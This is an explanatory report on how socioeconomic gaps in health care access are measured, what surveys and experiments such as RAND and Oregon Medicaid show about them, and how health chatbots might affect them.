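# Socioeconomic inequality in access to health care, and whether generative AI is likely to widen or narrow it

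## What access to health care means and how gaps in it are measured

Socioeconomic inequality in access to health care means that people with less income, less schooling or no health insurance tend to get less care than they need, to get it later, and to get lower-quality care. It exists under very different health systems, though its size varies considerably between countries. Researchers often describe it as a socioeconomic gradient, in which care improves step by step with income, education or occupational status, so people in the middle do worse than those at the top and better than those at the bottom.

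Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or speech in reply to a request, now lets anyone with a phone get health advice from a chatbot at any hour and at little or no cost. Some researchers expect this to help most the people who have the least access to doctors, while others expect the benefits to go mainly to people who already have good care. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but some is about measurement, because two people can look at the same figures and reach opposite conclusions about whether a gap has shrunk.

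### Access, use, quality and health

Access to health care means whether people can get the care they need when they need it, given cost, distance, waiting time, information and trust. *Patient-centred access to health care* (Levesque, Harris and Russell, 2013) reviews earlier definitions and describes access as an opportunity to move through a sequence of steps, in which a person recognises a need for care, looks for care, reaches it, obtains it, and receives something that suits the need. Each step depends on both the features of the service and the abilities of the person. For example, a casual worker may lose a day's pay to visit a free clinic. People may also not know that an existing service could help them, which counting clinics does not reveal.

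Use is the care that people obtain, such as doctor visits, hospital admissions or screening tests. Levesque and colleagues treat it as "realised access", and researchers often use it to measure access because visits are easier to count than opportunities to get care. It is an imperfect measure because someone who never sees a doctor may be healthy or may prefer to stay away, and someone who goes five times may be going back because the first four visits did not solve the problem.

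Quality is whether the care suits the problem and whether the provider delivers it well. Levesque and colleagues include quality in access, arguing that a person who can reach only an untrained practitioner does not have the same opportunity as a wealthier person who can see a specialist. Some other researchers would leave quality out of the definition. Keeping quality separate from access is useful when discussing AI, because a free chatbot can greatly increase the amount of advice people get whether or not the advice is right.

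Health depends on housing, work, food and smoking as well as on medicine, so equal access would not produce equal health. Nor does a narrower gap in health prove that access has improved.

Coverage, meaning health insurance or a public entitlement that pays for some or all of a person's care, helps people get access to care by lowering what they pay for it. But an insured person may still owe a large sum before the insurer starts to pay, or live hours from the nearest doctor who accepts the plan.

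### Equal care for equal need

Suppose people in a rich district and people in a poor district both see a doctor four times a year on average. The two districts use care equally, but if people in the poor district have more diabetes and heart disease, they are getting less care for each illness, and most people would call that unfair.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *What are health inequalities and why monitor them?* defines a health inequality as an observed difference between groups, and a health inequity as a difference that is unfair and that reasonable action could prevent or correct. Calling a difference an inequity requires a value judgement, and people can disagree about it. An equal distribution can also be inequitable. WHO gives the hypothetical example of a malaria programme that hands out the same number of insecticide-treated bed nets per person in towns and in the countryside.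 Malaria is generally more common in the countryside, so rural people would have less protection relative to their risk.

Health economists use the term horizontal equity for the principle that people with the same need should get the same medical care, whatever their incomes. To apply it, researchers must find out what care people need, and the simplest way is to ask them.

### Unmet need

Unmet need is care that a person needed but delayed or did not get. Eurostat (2024), the statistical office of the European Union, measures it by asking people whether they needed a medical or dental examination or treatment in the past twelve months and went without. Those who went without then give the main reason, such as cost, a waiting list, distance, lack of time because of work or caring for others, fear, or wanting to see whether the problem would go away. Eurostat groups cost, waiting lists and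 distance as "barriers of access". A worker who could not get time off therefore falls outside that headline group, although Levesque and colleagues would count this as a problem of access.

The measured gap between rich and poor can also depend on the denominator. Eurostat publishes unmet need both as a share of all people aged 16 or over and as a share of those who had a medical need (*Unmet health care needs statistics*, 2025). Suppose that 80 of 100 poor people need care and 8 of them go without, while 40 of 100 rich people need care and 4 of them go without. Unmet need is then 8% among the poor and 4% among the rich as a share of everyone, but 10% in both groups as a share of those who needed care.

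People can report only the unmet needs they know about, which is a serious weakness of asking them. *Measurement of unmet healthcare needs to assess progress on universal health coverage* describes a household survey in India in which 9.6% of respondents reported an unmet need in the past year, and the better-off did so more often than the poor. Yet 47% of respondents aged 30 or over had never had their blood pressure measured, and 95% of those with signs of likely depression had not sought care for it. Many did not know that they might be ill. *The prevalence and determinants of unmet healthcare needs in Bulgaria* describes an alternative measure, clinical unmet need, in which a clinician compares a person's care with medical guidelines. This is more objective, but it works only for a narrow set of conditions and is hard to collect in large surveys. Most comparisons between income groups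 therefore rely on self-report, and they may understate the gap wherever poorer people are less likely to recognise an illness. Self-report can also mislead in the other direction once chatbots are common, because a chatbot that persuades someone that a symptom deserves treatment may raise reported unmet need even though that person is now closer to care.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap between two groups is the difference between their rates, and the relative gap is the ratio. Suppose that unmet need falls from 20% to 17% among the poor and from 5% to 3% among the rich. The absolute gap narrows from 15 percentage points to 14, while the relative gap widens from 4 to about 5.7. This happens because unmet need falls by more percentage points among the poor (three against two) but by a larger proportion among the rich (40% against 15%).

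When a problem becomes rarer for everyone, the difference between two groups' rates commonly shrinks while the ratio between them grows. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, show that the two measures can move in opposite directions whenever both groups' rates rise or both fall. In Rwanda, for example, births to women aged 15 to 19 fell from 43.7 per 1,000 in 2015 to 35.2 in 2019, and the difference between the poorest and richest fifths shrank while the ratio grew (WHO, *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*).

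Whether the relative gap widens or narrows can also depend on whether researchers count the people who went without care or the people who got it. In the example above, the share of people with no unmet need rises from 80% to 83% among the poor and from 95% to 97% among the rich. The ratio of rich to poor therefore falls slightly, from 1.19 to 1.17, even though the relative gap in unmet need widens. The absolute gap falls from 15 points to 14 by either measure.

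The absolute gap is the better measure for someone who cares most about how many poor people go without care, while the ratio is better for someone who objects to the poor being several times worse off. WHO recommends reporting both. A claim that AI will "widen" or "narrow" inequality is ambiguous unless it specifies the outcome, the groups and the measure.

### The concentration index

A comparison of the richest and poorest groups leaves out everyone in between. The concentration index, which health economists use for this reason, draws on the whole population. The formula, in the version that the World Bank's *Analyzing Health Equity Using Household Survey Data* (2008) recommends for computation, is

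C = (2 / mean) × covariance of care with income rank

"Care" is the amount each person receives, and "income rank" is the person's position in the income distribution, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. The covariance is the average, across everyone, of each person's difference from mean care multiplied by their difference from the middle rank. It is positive when people with higher incomes get more care. Dividing by mean care makes the result independent of units, so visits per month and visits per year give the same answer.

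Suppose the members of five equal-sized income groups make 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 doctor visits a year, a mean of 4. Each group's rank is the midpoint of its range, so the poorest fifth, which covers 0 to 0.2, has rank 0.1.

| Income group | Visits a year | Visits minus mean | Income rank | Rank minus 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 2 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
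| Middle | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Richest fifth | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The products add up to 2.0, and their average, the covariance, is 0.4. The index is then C = (2 / 4) × 0.4 = 0.2. Zero would mean no relation between income and care, a positive value means that richer people get more care, and a negative value means that poorer people do. According to a rule of thumb passed on by the World Bank, multiplying the index by 75 gives the percentage of all care that would have to move from the richer half to the poorer half to bring the index to zero. Here that is 15%. Counting one person from each group, the five groups make 20 visits, and moving three of them (two from the richest to the poorest, one from the fourth group to the second) leaves everyone with four.

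The index is a relative measure. If everybody's visits doubled, it would stay at 0.2. If everybody gained one visit, it would fall to 0.16, although the differences between the groups would not change. Multiplying the index by the mean number of visits gives an absolute version, here 0.8 visits, which would double in the first case and stay the same in the second. *When the technical is also normative*, a critical assessment of these indices, treats the choice between the two versions as a value judgement.

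For yes-or-no outcomes such as vaccination or unmet need, the index cannot exceed 1 minus the share of people with the outcome. Where 80% of people have had a vaccine, its maximum is therefore 0.2, and comparing it with the index for a rare treatment would be misleading.

### Adjusting for need

The index of 0.2 in the example is not adjusted for illness. If poorer people are sicker, they would get more visits than richer people under an equal standard of care, so the true shortfall is larger than the raw figure. To correct for this, researchers use survey data to estimate how much care people of a given age, sex and state of health receive on average. They then predict how much care each person would get if income and other factors unrelated to need made no difference. The need-adjusted index is the index for actual care minus the index for predicted care.

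Suppose the predicted visits for the five groups, from poorest to richest, are 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3. The index for these figures is −0.1 because poorer groups need more care. The adjusted index is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, which is 50% larger than the raw index of 0.2.

The correction can change the conclusion. *Inequalities in the utilisation of health care services*, a study of 33 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives Estonia as an example. Before the adjustment, rich and poor Estonians were almost equally likely to have seen a specialist. The adjustment raised the probability by 8 percentage points for the richest fifth and lowered it by 3 points for the poorest fifth, revealing a gap between them.

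The adjustment depends on how well surveys measure need. They usually record age, sex, people's rating of their own health and whether illness limits their daily activities. The World Bank points out that the method treats every remaining difference in care as unrelated to need, so if the poor have illnesses that these questions miss, the estimated gap will be too small. The method also takes the average treatment of sick people as the norm, so a health system that neglected rich and poor diabetics equally would show no inequity.

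### What generative AI might do

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI model that powers chatbots. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It composes each reply piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, sometimes with the help of a web search or documents the user supplies. It can therefore discuss almost any symptom in plain words and in many languages, but a fluent reply may be wrong, and the reply depends on what the user thinks to mention.

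A health chatbot is an LLM product that people use directly for health questions. It may be a general one, such as ChatGPT, or a specialised one that a hospital or insurer offers its patients. Clinical decision support is software that advises health workers during care. It is much older than LLMs, and many systems still apply fixed rules, for example to warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly. Newer systems use an LLM to read visit notes and comment on the diagnosis or treatment. The difference matters for access because a person with no doctor can use a chatbot, while decision support helps only patients who have already reached a health worker.

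Generative AI systems might do four kinds of jobs, which correspond roughly to different steps in getting care. They can inform people by explaining a symptom, a diagnosis or a test result, which affects whether people recognise a need at all. They can triage, judging how urgent a problem is and whether it calls for an ambulance, an appointment or a few days' rest. They can support a patient over time, for instance with reminders and answers to everyday questions about diabetes or depression. They can also help with insurance and bills by working out what a plan pays for, filling in an application or drafting an appeal against a refusal.

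Triage is the task that the usual measures capture least well. Good triage sends some people to a doctor sooner and spares others an unnecessary trip, so it can raise or lower the number of visits. If poorer people made fewer visits after they took up chatbots, the concentration index would shift in favour of the rich. The chatbots might have saved them pointless appointments or discouraged them from getting care they needed, and only information about each person's condition could distinguish the two.

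## What surveys and records show about gaps in care by income, education and coverage

Survey estimates of the share of American adults who go without care in a year because of cost range from 6% to 50%. Most of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count.

The main federal source is the National Health Interview Survey, which interviews a national sample of households throughout the year. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives the survey's results for 2025. *How Does Cost Affect Access to Health Care?* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, combines several of the survey's questions for 2024. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks about medical care in its yearly survey of household finances, which reached nearly 13,000 adults in October 2025 according to American Banker's *Fed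 survey*. Its *Economic Hardships* reports the medical results.

KFF also runs its own polls. KFF's *Americans’ Challenges with Health Care Costs* (2021), updated in October 2026, draws on several of them, including the survey of more than 25,000 adults in KFF's *Survey* (2026). KFF (2026) dates that survey to May 2026. The newest figure is from the polling firm Gallup, in Maese (2026), *Healthcare Costs Force One in Three Americans to Skip Needed Care*. The Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that studies health care, surveyed 9,360 adults between May and July 2026. *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts* (Steinzor, 2026) reports the results, mostly for the 7,362 respondents aged 19 to 64.

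| Source | Year | What counts as going without care because of cost | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norris and colleagues | 2025 | Did not get needed medical care | 6% |
| KFF | 2024 | Delayed or did not get medical or mental health care, or cut back on medicines | 17% |
| Federal Reserve | 2025 | Went without some form of medical care | 26% |
| KFF | 2026 | Skipped or postponed needed care | 28% |
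| Maese | 2026 | Skipped needed care | About 33% |
| Steinzor | 2026 | Did not get needed care (ages 19 to 64 only) | 50% |

The 6% and the 17% come from the same federal survey a year apart, so nearly all the difference is because the 17% also counts delays, mental health care and medicines. The Commonwealth Fund has usually counted anyone who reports at least one of several problems, including unfilled prescriptions, skipped tests and missed visits. It also leaves out people aged 65 and over, nearly all of whom have public insurance through Medicare. Comparing groups within one survey is therefore much more reliable than comparing one survey with another.

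### Income

Poorer Americans skip care more often in every one of these surveys that reports income, but the size of the gap varies. USAFacts' *How many people skip medical treatment due to healthcare costs?*, whose totals match the Federal Reserve's, reports that 38% of people with family incomes under $25,000 skipped some medical treatment because of cost in 2025, compared with 13% of those with incomes over $100,000. KFF finds a much smaller gap, with 32% of lower-income adults skipping or postponing care, compared with 28% of all adults. The gap is smaller partly because the figure for all adults includes lower-income adults, and because KFF's lower-income group is broad, generally including households with incomes up to $40,000 a year.

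The income gradient is clearer for medicines. In a KFF poll of March 2026, 52% of adults in households with incomes under $40,000 had not taken a medicine as prescribed in the past year because of cost, for instance by leaving a prescription unfilled or cutting pills in half. The share was 47% for households between $40,000 and $90,000 and about 30% for those above $90,000.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Gallup and West Health, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 6,296 adults in late 2024 and classed 11% as "cost desperate", meaning that they had recently been unable to afford both care and medicine. The share was 25% in households with incomes under $24,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *35% of Americans cannot afford or access healthcare* reports that this low-income share had risen sharply since 2021, while middle- and high-income households saw no meaningful change, so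 the gap between income groups had widened. CBS News' *Less than half of Americans can afford quality healthcare, Gallup finds* (2026) reports that worries about medical bills and prescription costs rose across income groups in 2025. But the Federal Reserve's figure for all adults fell from 28% in 2024 to 26% in 2025.

Eurostat's survey of income and living conditions found that about 2.4% of people aged 16 or over in the EU went without a medical examination or treatment in 2023 because of cost, distance or a waiting list. People in the poorest fifth were at least twice as likely to report this as people in the richest fifth. The closest American figure is 6% rather than 28%, because Eurostat doesn't count people who only postponed care.

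The income gap also differs between European countries in size and cause. Greeks pay a large part of their medical costs themselves, and poor Greeks report unmet need far more often than rich ones. Estonia also has one of the highest overall rates of unmet need in the EU, but the main cause is waiting lists, which delay care for people at every income level. The difference between income groups is much smaller there.

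Income is also linked to the kind of care people get. *Inequalities in access to medical care by income in developed countries* (Van Doorslaer, Masseria and Koolman, 2006) compared people with similar needs in 21 OECD countries. In most of the countries, income made no difference to visits to general practitioners (GPs), and where it did, the poor often went more. But in every country with data, people with higher incomes were more likely to see a specialist than poorer people in similar health. A later OECD study of 33 countries found the same contrast, and also that better-off people get more dental care and more preventive care, such as cancer screening.

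Several barriers could explain this pattern. A GP is usually nearby and cheap or free, whereas seeing a specialist may require a referral, a longer journey, a private fee or persistence. Whichever matters most, rich and poor people in a country can have the same number of doctor visits while the poor get less of the care that follows the first visit.

Hospital treatment in England's National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients, so price cannot directly explain differences in its waiting times. The King's Fund, a health policy charity, found in 2021 that about 7% of people on the waiting list in the most deprived areas had waited over a year, compared with about 4% in the least deprived. In a breakdown NHS England published in July 2025, the figures were about 3.1% and 2.7%. The ratio between the two groups fell from about 1.8 to about 1.15, although the two analyses may have used different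 methods.

The narrowing is only limited evidence that access has become more equal. Deprivation is measured here by area, so a poor patient in a prosperous town counts as well-off, which blurs any difference between rich and poor. Waiting lists also include only people whom a doctor has already referred, so they leave out anyone who never sees a GP about a painful hip or whose GP does not refer them.

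In most of the world, price remains a much larger obstacle. The 2025 global monitoring report by WHO and the World Bank estimated that 4.6 billion people lacked full coverage of essential health services and that 2.1 billion suffered financial hardship from paying for care. The share of the world's people in hardship fell from 34% in 2000 to 26% in 2022, but about three-quarters of the poorest faced it in 2022, compared with fewer than one in 25 of the richest. Some of that gap comes from the definition, which counts almost any payment for care as hardship when a household is already below the poverty line. The figures also leave out people who spent nothing because they could not afford care, so a fall in hardship can mean either that care became cheaper or that people got less of it.

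### Education

Researchers publish fewer figures by education than by income, and the two are hard to separate because people with more schooling tend to earn more. Still, the gaps by education closely resemble those by income. In *Inequalities in utilisation of general practitioner and specialist services in 9 European countries*, Stirbu, Kunst and colleagues (2011) found that in most of the countries, people with less schooling saw GPs about as often as people with more. People with more schooling saw specialists significantly more often in every country except the Netherlands. In most countries, the gap in specialist visits was large among people with chronic illnesses, who stand to gain most from specialist care. Visit counts are better evidence of gaps by education than survey questions about unmet need, because people report only the needs they recognise.

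Schooling also affects what people get out of care once they have it. Goldman and Smith (2002), in *Can patient self-management help explain the SES health gradient?*, studied Americans with HIV or diabetes, which both require demanding daily treatment. Better-educated patients followed their treatment more closely, and among those with HIV this accounted for much of the difference in health between education groups. The data are old, and the HIV regimens of the 1990s were much more demanding than today's. But patients with diabetes still have to understand their instructions well enough to adjust food, medicines and sometimes insulin on their own between appointments.

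### Insurance coverage

In the United States, people with higher incomes are generally more likely to have health insurance. *Key Facts about the Uninsured Population* (Tolbert, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) uses the American Community Survey, a large federal household survey, to calculate uninsured rates for people under 65 in 2024. The rate was 16.5% both for people in poverty and for those with incomes between one and two times the poverty line. It was 11.5% for those between two and four times the line, and 4.5% for those above that.

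Differences in care between the insured and the uninsured are larger than most differences by income. In 2024, 46.2% of uninsured adults under 65 had not seen a doctor or other health professional in the past year, compared with 14.7% of those with private insurance and 12.8% of those with public coverage. Because of cost, 38.6% of the uninsured had delayed or skipped care or medicines, compared with 17.0% of those with private coverage and 18.8% of those with public coverage. Among adults with diabetes, 42.2% of the uninsured had delayed or gone without needed medical care because of cost, compared with 11.1% of the insured.

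Public and private coverage are nearly tied even though people on Medicaid, the public programme for Americans with low incomes, are much poorer on average than people with insurance through a job. Medicaid charges patients little or nothing for a visit, which may offset much of this disadvantage. But in a December 2025 survey of working-age adults by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, 57% of those with Medicaid had trouble affording medical care, against almost 40% of those with insurance from an employer, according to Kiowa County Press' *Nearly half of adults struggled to afford healthcare last year, survey finds*. Both results can be true because a very poor household can get care and still struggle to pay a small charge or the bill for a service Medicaid doesn't cover.

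The Commonwealth Fund counts insured people as underinsured if their plan leaves them with high costs relative to their income. *Uninsured rates are rising in the U.S., and underinsurance is common* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the threshold as out-of-pocket spending of at least 10% of income (5% for people below twice the poverty line) or a deductible of at least 5% of income. The deductible is what patients pay before the insurer starts to contribute. By this definition, 23% of working-age adults were underinsured in 2026. In the 2024 edition of the Commonwealth Fund's survey, *The State of Health Insurance Coverage in the U.S.*, nearly three in five underinsured adults had avoided needed care because of its cost.

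Tolbert and colleagues estimate that 52.2% of uninsured people in 2024 qualified for Medicaid or subsidised insurance. Among uninsured adults, 61.7% said they had no insurance because it was unaffordable, and 21.0% said signing up was difficult. Better information and help with forms could therefore reach a substantial number of people, but nearly half of the uninsured qualified for neither Medicaid nor a subsidy.

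### American coverage since late 2025

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created marketplaces where people without insurance from an employer or the government can buy a plan, with subsidies that depend on income. Congress increased the subsidies in 2021, but the increase expired at the end of 2025. The average premium that marketplace customers pay then rose 58%, from $113 to $178 a month, according to KFF. People with higher incomes also paid more, because those above four times the poverty line lost their subsidies entirely.

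The number of people who had signed up and paid for ACA marketplace insurance fell to 19.2 million in February 2026. KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* compares this with 22.1 million in 2025, while KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* uses 21.8 million. KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026) reports that the decline continued into the summer, with enrolment in the whole market for individually bought insurance 18% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. The Trump administration attributes the fall in marketplace enrolment to its campaign against fraud. If some of the missing enrolments were fraudulent, removing them would not have deprived anyone of care, but the fall came just after a steep rise in premiums, which suggests that price played a large part.

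Some people who leave the marketplaces find a job with insurance or qualify for a public programme, so not all of them become uninsured. In January 2026, before any survey could have measured the change, *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) described millions of people as suddenly lacking any coverage. The best federal estimates so far, from the National Health Interview Survey, put the number of uninsured people at 29.8 million, or 8.8% of the population, between February and June 2026, compared with 28.0 million, or 8.3%, in 2025 (Briones and Cohen, 2026, *Health Insurance Coverage*). The difference of 1.8 million is small enough to be due to sampling chance.

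Two other figures are similar. In KFF's polling, 9% of the people who had marketplace plans in 2025 said they were uninsured in 2026, which would be about 2 million people. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for Congress, estimated in December 2024 that letting the larger subsidies lapse would add 2.2 million uninsured people in 2026 and 3.7 million in 2027. The early evidence is therefore close to the CBO's projection, though the federal survey results alone are also consistent with no change.

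The Commonwealth Fund reports a steeper rise in the uninsured rate among working-age adults, from 8.9% in 2024 to 11.2% in 2026, and this one is statistically significant. Its 2026 rate is not far from the federal estimate of 12.6% for adults aged 18 to 64. The surveys disagree mainly about 2024. *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026), from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the rate for that age group at 11.6% in both 2024 and 2025. The Fund's 2024 figure was probably too low, which would exaggerate the increase. Insurance Business' *US uninsured rate holds at 7.9% for 2025* (2026) reports the Census Bureau's national rate, which is lower than the CDC's 8.3% partly because it counts only people who lacked coverage for the whole year.

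It is too early to say whether the gap in coverage between rich and poor has widened. The Commonwealth Fund found that 17% of low-income adults were uninsured in 2026, and that both marketplace and Medicaid coverage had fallen in this group. In the federal survey, 18.4% of adults below the poverty line were uninsured in the first half of 2026, not clearly different from 22.7% in 2022.

The changes to Medicaid will affect the poor more directly. The 2025 budget law requires most adults who gained Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act's expansion to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, and states must check their eligibility every six months. The work rule applies in 44 states from 1 January 2027, or earlier if a state chooses, according to KFF's *What Could Medicaid Work Requirements Mean for SSI Applicants?* (2026). The law exempts people who are "medically frail", but KFF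 warns that some of them may find it difficult to qualify for the exemption. Newsday reports a CBO estimate that the Medicaid changes could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade. Tolbert and colleagues report a projected increase of more than 14 million in 2034 when the marketplace changes and the end of the larger subsidies are included.

### Quality once people reach care

Tolbert and colleagues report that even after uninsured Americans are admitted to hospital, they receive fewer diagnostic tests and treatments than insured patients and are more likely to die there. Some of the difference in deaths may arise because uninsured people arrive with undiagnosed or untreated illnesses, which would reflect a lack of access to care before the hospital stay.

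Even when care is free, providers differ in what they can offer. The Health Foundation, a British charity, calculated in *Level or not?* (2020) that English GP practices in more deprived areas received about 7% less funding per patient than others after allowing for patients' greater needs. Each GP in the most deprived areas also looked after almost 10% more patients. Poorer patients more often have several illnesses, which are harder to deal with in one appointment when GPs have less time per patient.

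Patients' records make it hard to separate the quality of the doctor from the condition of the patient. Das, Holla and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in India by training local people to present the same symptoms to every provider, so that any difference in treatment came from the provider. In rural Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the providers they sampled reported no medical qualification. Correct diagnoses were rare, incorrect treatments were common, and trained doctors followed clinical checklists only slightly better than untrained ones. More visits to providers like these would raise measured use of care but do little for patients' health.

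Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) compared death rates from treatable conditions in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in countries whose health systems perform well. They estimated that shortcomings in health care caused 8.6 million deaths a year. Of those who died, 5.0 million had used the health system and received poor care, and 3.6 million had not used it. This split relies on strong assumptions about how many sick people sought care, but it suggests that in much of the world poor treatment kills at least as many people as lack of contact with a clinic.

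### Life expectancy and the problem of cause

Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001–2014*, linked American tax and death records, with 1.4 billion yearly observations of individuals. At age 40, men in the richest 1% could expect to live 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1%, and for women the gap was 10.1 years. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 years for women in the top 5% of incomes, but by only 0.3 years for men and almost nothing for women in the bottom 5%.

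These figures are now more than a decade old, and later estimates mostly group people by education. Case and Deaton (2023) found that in 1992, 25-year-old Americans with a university degree could expect to live about 2.5 years longer than those without one. By 2021 the gap was about 8.5 years, partly because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of the growth before the pandemic may also reflect a change in who lacks a degree, because as more people graduate, those who don't are more likely to have had a difficult start in life.

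None of these gaps can be attributed to medical care alone. Norway gives all its residents public health coverage, yet Kinge, Modalsli and colleagues (2019) found a life expectancy gap of 13.8 years for men and 8.4 years for women between its richest and poorest 1%. Within the United States, Chetty and colleagues found that poor people lived longer in some places than in others, and that these differences correlated with local rates of smoking and other health behaviours but not significantly with measures of access to medical care. Comparisons between places are crude, however, because local averages can hide large differences in who gets treatment.

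Illness also lowers income, because sick people work less. Chetty and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each year's deaths with income two years earlier, but someone with a long illness may have been earning less for decades. Childhood health and family background affect schooling, earnings and adult health.

The same difficulty applies to comparisons of insured and uninsured people. Some people go without insurance because they feel well, and 28.0% of the uninsured adults in Tolbert and colleagues' figures said they did not need or want it. Including these people makes the uninsured look healthier and may hide some of the harm of lacking coverage. Others fall ill and lose their job and insurance as a result, which makes the uninsured look sicker. Researchers cannot tell from a survey how far these effects cancel out, but they can learn much more when a lottery decides who gets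 insurance.

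## What experiments show about the causes of the gaps

Two large American experiments randomly gave people different health insurance, so any later difference in their care or health came from the insurance and not from differences between the people who chose each plan. Other experiments changed people's wealth, medical knowledge or distance from a clinic. Comparing the experiments helps to separate the barriers that information, including from a chatbot, can lower, such as not knowing that a symptom is serious, from those it cannot, such as the price of an operation.

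### Price

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran the first of these experiments between 1971 and 1982. It randomly assigned 2,750 families, with more than 7,700 people under 65, to insurance plans for three to five years. Some families got free care. Others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit that depended on income and never exceeded $1,000. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarises the results.

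People who paid part of the bill made one or two fewer doctor visits a year than people with free care, and had 20% fewer hospital stays. Total spending on care was 20% lower among people who paid 25% of their bills, and about 30% lower among those who paid 95%. Most of the saving came from people not seeking care at all. Once someone had seen a doctor, price had only a modest effect on their treatment. Price therefore mainly affects whether people decide to see a doctor, and many might now consult a chatbot when making that decision.

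Adults who had to pay were about a third less likely to seek treatment, both for conditions that medicine treats very effectively and for those it rarely helps. In a given year, 28% of adults with free care sought treatment for an acute condition that medicine treats very effectively, compared with 19% of adults who had to pay. For conditions that treatment rarely helps, the shares were 11% and 7%. Patients may have been unable to tell which problems needed a doctor, in which case better information would have helped them spend their money well. Or they may have known and still been unwilling to pay. The results fit either explanation.

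Having to pay for care did no measurable harm to the average participant's health. But the poorest and sickest 6% did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions measured, including high blood pressure. Among all participants with high blood pressure, free care lowered diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) by 1.9 mm Hg on average, by 3.5 among those on low incomes and by 1.1 among those on high incomes. Blood pressure fell because people saw doctors more often, and the doctors found and treated high blood pressure that had gone untreated. These patients lacked information about their own health that they could get only by having someone take a reading.

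Everyone in the RAND experiment had insurance that capped their costs, so it cannot show the effects of being uninsured. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2013), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, also point out that people offered the less generous plans were more likely to refuse to take part or to drop out, which could distort the comparison. They still conclude that people use less care when they have to pay more for it.

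### Coverage

In 2008 Oregon could cover only some of the almost 90,000 people on its Medicaid waiting list, so it drew about 30,000 names by lottery. Winners could apply for coverage with no charges for care and a premium of at most $20 a month. Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013), in *The Oregon Experiment*, interviewed 12,229 winners and losers in the Portland area, on average 25 months after the lottery began, and measured their blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar.

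Many winners never enrolled, because they did not apply or did not qualify. Winning raised a person's chance of having Medicaid by only 24.1 percentage points. If the lottery affected people only by getting them into Medicaid, the whole difference between winners and losers comes from the roughly one in four whose coverage changed, and the effect of Medicaid on those people is about four times that difference. The table gives the effects calculated this way. The confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fits the data, so chance alone could explain a result whose interval includes zero.

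| Outcome | People who did not win | Change with Medicaid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office visits in the past year | 5.5 | +2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Got all the care they needed | 61.0% | +11.4 points | 3.6 to 19.2 |
| Medical costs above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.5 points | −8.3 to −0.7 |
| Signs of depression on a screening test | 30.0% | −9.2 points | −16.7 to −1.6 |
| New diagnosis of diabetes | 1.1% | +3.8 points | 1.9 to 5.7 |
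| High blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 points | −7.2 to 4.5 |
| High cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 points | −7.8 to 2.9 |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | −0.9 points | −4.4 to 2.6 |

Medicaid increased office visits by about half, reduced depression by about 30%, and nearly eliminated medical costs large enough to ruin a household. It made no significant difference to blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar.

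Adding the 11.4 points to the 61.0% suggests that, even with free coverage, more than a quarter of people would have gone without some care they needed. This estimate is rough because some people who lost the lottery had other coverage, but it implies that price was not the only barrier to care, even for adults below the poverty line.

Baicker and colleagues found no significant change in emergency visits when they interviewed people. Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, used hospital records instead of people's memories and found that Medicaid raised emergency visits by about 40%. The increase included visits for problems that a GP can usually treat, so some patients might have benefited from advice about where to go.

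### Coverage and deaths

Few adults of working age die in any one year, so researchers need very large groups to find out whether insurance saves lives. The Affordable Care Act made such a study possible because the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to extend Medicaid to all adults with low incomes. Many states did so in 2014, and others did so later or not at all.

Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2019), in *Medicaid and Mortality*, linked survey answers to Medicaid and death records for about 566,000 people who were aged 55 to 64 in 2014 and had a low income or had not finished high school. Before some states expanded Medicaid, death rates followed similar trends in those states and the others. Afterwards, Medicaid enrolment rose by 12.8 percentage points in the expansion states relative to the others, and the annual death rate fell by 0.132 points, or 9.4% of the average rate. The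 fall grew from 0.089 points in the first year to 0.208 in the fourth.

Several checks support the conclusion that Medicaid caused the fall. Deaths from disease declined, but deaths from external causes such as car accidents did not, and death rates did not change among people aged 65 or over, who already had Medicare. The size of the effect is harder to accept. If every life saved belonged to a new enrollee, Medicaid must have cut the enrollees' annual risk of death by about one percentage point, when the average risk for the whole group would have been only about 1.6% without the expansion. That is possible if the enrollees were unusually sick. Some probably were, since hospitals can sign up uninsured patients when they arrive.

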